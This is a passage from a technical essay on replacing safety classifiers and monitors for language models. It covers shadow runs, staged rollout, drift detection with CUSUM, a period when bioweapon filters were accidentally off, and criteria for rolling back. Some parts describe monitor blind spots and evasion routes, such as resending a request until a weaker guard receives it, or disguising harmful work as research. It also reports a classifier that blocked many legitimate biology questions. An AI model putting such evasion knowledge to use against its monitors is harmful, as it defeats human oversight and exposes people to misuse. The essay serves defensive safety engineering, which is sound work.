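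The updates also changed research results. HELM, a public benchmark, ranked 37 language models by how much toxic text they wrote, using Perspective scores collected at different times. HELM had been running for only about six months when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the text in April 2023. The share of toxic text changed for 13 models, and one OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a control set of texts and rescoring it every time the benchmark adds a model. If the control scores have changed, the older results need rescoring. An operator who rents a safety component could run the same check each day by rescoring a few hundred saved cases.

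Perspective is closing. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service. It offers no direct help with migration and mentions only that various tools inspired by Perspective are available. Discourse, which makes forum software with a Perspective plugin, recommends moving to general language models through its own AI plugin.

Those users will move from a classifier trained for one task to a prompted language model, and will have to choose new thresholds. Perspective's scores are based on the assumption that half of all comments are toxic, so a score of 0.8 isn't the probability that a comment on an ordinary forum is toxic. Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's documentation. A replacement that reads whole comments should therefore disagree with Perspective on some long ones, and the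 replacement may well be right in those cases.

Anyone who wants to compare a replacement with Perspective on their own comments has to collect Perspective's scores before the service ends. Hartmann and colleagues have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so some comparisons will remain possible. But searching for new inputs on which the two disagree requires scoring those inputs with Perspective, which will be impossible from January 2027.

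### Agreeing on the tests before the change

A margin is more convincing if someone outside the company knew it before the test. Medical regulators have a formal arrangement for this. In the United States, a manufacturer that significantly changes an AI medical device normally needs a new authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). However, it can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, the criteria for accepting them, and their risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

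A plan for a guard model might allow retraining on new attacks if the upper bound on the loss of recall stays below 1 percentage point in every group. The plan wouldn't cover replacing the guard with an activation probe, which would need its own tests, for example on very long texts. People seldom try to fool medical devices, so a safety developer has more to keep secret than a device maker. The developer could give the test cases to an outside auditor and publish only the margins and results.

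Anthropic's August 2026 rewrite of a biology classifier shows what the public learns without such a plan. The company had launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions and sent them to Opus 5, which is less capable in the subject. Anthropic knew this would block many legitimate users but considered the possible misuse too dangerous to risk.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company revised the classifier. It rewrote the classifier's constitution, the set of rules that separates permitted from blocked content, and described harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 can now answer many more everyday questions about symptoms and lab results, but it still sends requests about virology, toxicology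 and molecular design to Opus 5.

Anthropic's published figure on false alarms is that biology requests sent to Opus 5 fell by about 85% across its products in its tests. The announcement gives no miss rate for either version of the classifier, only a statement that Anthropic had verified the new one "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research.

The 85% reduction is compatible with almost any loss of recall. Suppose the old classifier stopped 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and the new one stops only 150 of those requests. The 150 could include all ten harmful requests or none of them. Anthropic warns that sophisticated attackers make dangerous work look like ordinary research. These are the attacks a classifier is most likely to start missing when it becomes more lenient towards requests that look harmless.

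Labelling some of the newly permitted requests would help somewhat. If reviewers checked 300 at random and found none harmful, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% were, but out of a million requests that could still mean almost 10,000 harmful ones. A test on known harmful requests, including disguised ones, would be more informative. Anthropic may have run one and kept the details private for good reasons. But it could publish an upper bound on the loss of recall and the number of test cases used without helping attackers much.

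### Running in shadow on the real servers

In a shadow deployment, both components run on live exchanges, but only the original's decisions take effect. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used one to measure how often their new classifiers would flag real traffic. In the earlier example of 10 million exchanges, shadowing all the traffic would record all 45 exchanges that the original catches and the replacement misses. If the developer shadowed only 1% of the traffic to save compute, the chance of recording at least one of them would be 36%.

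A shadow run can't show what would have happened if the replacement's decisions had taken effect. When the original blocks a request, nobody learns what the user would have asked next if it had been allowed. Attackers also see only the original's decisions, so they keep probing it for weaknesses. The replacement could run in shadow for months without receiving the attack that would defeat it.

Shadow runs are better at exposing faults in the software and hardware around a model, provided the replacement runs on the servers it will use after release. The same weights can behave differently on different servers, as Anthropic found in 2025. It runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip and aims for equivalent quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how three overlapping faults made Claude's answers worse in August and September:

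- **Routing:** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for a coming version that could read a million tokens.
- **Corrupted output:** From 25 August, a badly configured optimization on Google's TPU chips sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters.
- **Lost tokens:** In late August, new code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden fault in the TPU's compiler.

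The compiler fault is the clearest example of equivalent versions behaving differently. For each token it writes, Claude calculates the probability of every possible token and picks from the most likely ones. Claude calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Operations that should have identified the same token as the most likely sometimes identified different ones, and the most likely token could be left out of the choice.

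Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a related symptom in December 2024. They removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time, and turning on debugging tools could change the outcome. Anthropic has since switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient.

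These faults affected chat models, but many guard models generate their verdicts with the same kind of software. If the software drops the most likely token when a guard is choosing between "safe" and "unsafe", the guard gives the opposite verdict. Such a fault could reverse even confident decisions, whereas quantization mostly changes borderline ones.

Anthropic's benchmarks and safety evaluations didn't detect the decline users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a corrupted token may not change a test score. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints increased on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers.

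Anthropic's incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), did not list the older Opus 3 model as affected until 12 September, more than two weeks after the fault began. According to The Decoder, Anthropic identified the problems only after many reports from users. A faulty monitor would be harder to notice, because someone whose harmful request gets through has no reason to complain.

Anthropic responded with more sensitive evaluations and a plan to run them continuously on its production systems. Developers of safety components can similarly send the saved test cases to the live servers every day and compare the scores with the frozen ones. Repeating each case many times would help reveal intermittent faults.

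Later changes have caused similar trouble. According to the blogger ice-ice-bear (2026), a March 2026 change by Anthropic was meant to delete old reasoning from sessions idle for more than an hour, but it deleted reasoning on every turn. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the problems with its coding tool, Claude Code, had specific technical causes and that it had shipped fixes.

### Releasing to a small share of traffic

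The replacement's decisions now take effect for, say, 1% of users. It handles about 100,000 of 10 million exchanges, and only one of those is likely to be harmful, so the developer learns almost nothing about recall at this step but can detect a rise in false alarms. If the original flags 0.1% of harmless exchanges and the replacement flags 0.2%, there will be about 200 flags instead of 100, far more than chance would explain. The developer also learns whether blocking works and whether users wait longer for answers.

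Assigning whole accounts to the replacement is safer than assigning single requests. If requests are assigned separately, an attacker could resend one until the weaker component receives it, as with randomly chosen cascade settings. But if whole accounts are assigned, any fault affects the same people repeatedly.

During the routing fault at Anthropic, once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. At first 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted, but the change on 29 August increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August (InfoQ, 2025). About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted during the incident.

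If a monitor with 90% recall stopped catching anything on the servers that handled those 16% of requests, its overall recall would fall to about 76%, but its recall would be zero for an attacker whose messages kept going to those servers. Developers should measure recall separately for each group of servers, using known harmful requests, and repeat the test each time they increase the replacement's share of traffic.

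### Checking that the component runs at all

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons didn't run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* gives the details from Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated roughly 133 million exchanges. Anthropic's suppliers had vetted them, but the company concedes in the report that someone with malicious intent could probably have got a job at a supplier.

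A configuration flag meant only for internal use caused the lapse by turning off the blocking on these platforms. It also turned off the logging, so nobody could later find the flagged exchanges without going back to the raw transcripts. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the same document, also attributes the lapse to an "internal use" flag.

This was a failure of coverage, not the result of Anthropic swapping a good classifier for a worse one. Comparing two classifiers would not have revealed it, because neither would have received the traffic. But a new component usually comes with new settings, so the same failure could easily happen during a replacement.

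Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the models, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 of the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a few conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. This is reassuring, but the result depends on how many harmful transcripts Sonnet 5 missed.

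A review of past transcripts can also miss incidents because it overlooks some of the transcripts. In a separate investigation, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations for cases in which Claude had gained access to real computer systems. The company overlooked a set of transcripts, in which it later found a fourth incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts.

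Comparing the number of exchanges the model handled with the number of verdicts the classifier recorded could have exposed the gap on the contractor platforms within a day. The number of exchanges must come from a separate system, such as billing, because a setting that turns off logging could otherwise lower both counts. Each day, the operator can also send a few known harmful requests through every route, including those for staff and contractors, and confirm that the system blocks and records them.

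Anthropic's first Risk Report, in February 2026, did not consider the contractor platforms as a source of risk. The company now rates the risk at that time as low instead of very low, and believes that other, similar gaps are more likely than it had thought. Zvi quotes another example from the August report, in which filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had not worked for several generations of models, and nobody had noticed.

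### Noticing a decline after release

A replacement can get worse after release as attackers learn its weaknesses or users start asking for different things. The number of exchanges it blocks is a poor warning sign, because that number leaves out the harmful exchanges it misses.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* describes a way to look for a decline without labels. Small probes read the classifier's internal state and estimate the probability that each verdict is correct. One probe handles "safe" verdicts and another handles "unsafe" ones, because the two kinds of verdict go wrong in different ways. The monitor then uses a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to check whether doubtful verdicts have become more common. In its standard form, the sum S changes after each exchange to

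max(0, S + x − k),

where x is 1 for a doubtful verdict and 0 otherwise, and k is a little above the normal share of doubtful verdicts. In ordinary traffic S stays near zero, and the alarm sounds if it passes a limit h. Suppose 1% of verdicts are normally doubtful, k is 0.015 and h is 15. If the share rises to 3%, S grows by 0.015 per exchange on average and reaches the limit after about 1,000 exchanges.

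The researchers tested the monitor on Llama Guard 3 with ten simulated attack campaigns, each using a category of harm that the probes hadn't seen in training. They ran each campaign ten times, gradually raising its share of traffic from zero to 30%. The monitor detected the campaign in all 100 runs, at a median of 11.5% of traffic, but it also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs without an attack. A simpler test, which compares the distribution of the classifier's recent scores with earlier ones, also detected the campaign in all 100 runs. It was slightly slower, at a median of 13.4% of traffic, but raised no false alarms.

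Both methods detect attacks only when they make up a large share of traffic. By the time a campaign reached 11.5% of traffic, roughly 400 of its exchanges had already arrived. In the earlier example, only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and doubling that rate would hardly affect either test.

A monitor can also come to treat attacks as normal. In a further experiment, the researchers ran five sequences of attack campaigns and, after each repair, reset the monitor using traffic that included the latest attack. Two sequences ended with a campaign that raised no alarm. A developer who resets a monitor should therefore save the traffic from before the first attack and keep comparing new traffic with it.

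Running the original on a random sample, as in the audit of a cascade, can reveal smaller losses. If the sample covers 5% of the 10 million exchanges, it will include an average of 2.25 lost catches for the replacement that loses 45, with a 67% chance of including at least two. For a replacement that loses only two catches in 10 million exchanges, the chance that the sample includes both is 0.25%. Two confirmed losses in one sample would therefore be a sensible reason to return to the original.

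### Returning to the original

A developer can write the triggers down before the release, with a number for each:

- The random sample contains two or more confirmed lost catches.
- The replacement passes a known request for the most severe kind of harm.
- The classifier has recorded fewer verdicts than the model has handled exchanges.
- The scores on the saved test cases change when nobody has released an update.

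The last two may have causes that switching back to the original wouldn't fix, but the original can take over while engineers investigate. An alarm from the CUSUM monitor is better treated as a reason to label more cases, because many of its alarms are false.

People under pressure to continue may explain away a warning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, but human reviewers sometimes dismissed the flags as false positives, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. In April 2026 it also froze all changes to these environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments, and required each repaired one to pass a new review before returning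 to use. OpenAI likewise released its GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

A team can repair the replacement instead of returning to the original, but a repaired component is a new replacement and needs the same tests. In one case from *Regime-Conditional Verification*, refitting the probes couldn't restore performance, so the researchers fine-tuned the classifier. Its recall rose by about 6 points, but in four of five runs it blocked more harmless content than the limit they had set in advance. It met both limits only after they refitted the probe to the new version. A vendor's update also calls for new tests, and Lee and colleagues' rules for the Jev judge require them after every version change.

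A developer can return to the original only if it still works and there is enough computing capacity to run it on all traffic. Reserving that capacity uses up part of the saving that motivated the replacement. If the original is a probe, it may no longer work if the monitored model has been fine-tuned since the probe was replaced. Switching back can also take time, as when OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the previous GPT-4o. A practice run before release would show how long the replacement's faults would continue after someone decides to withdraw it.
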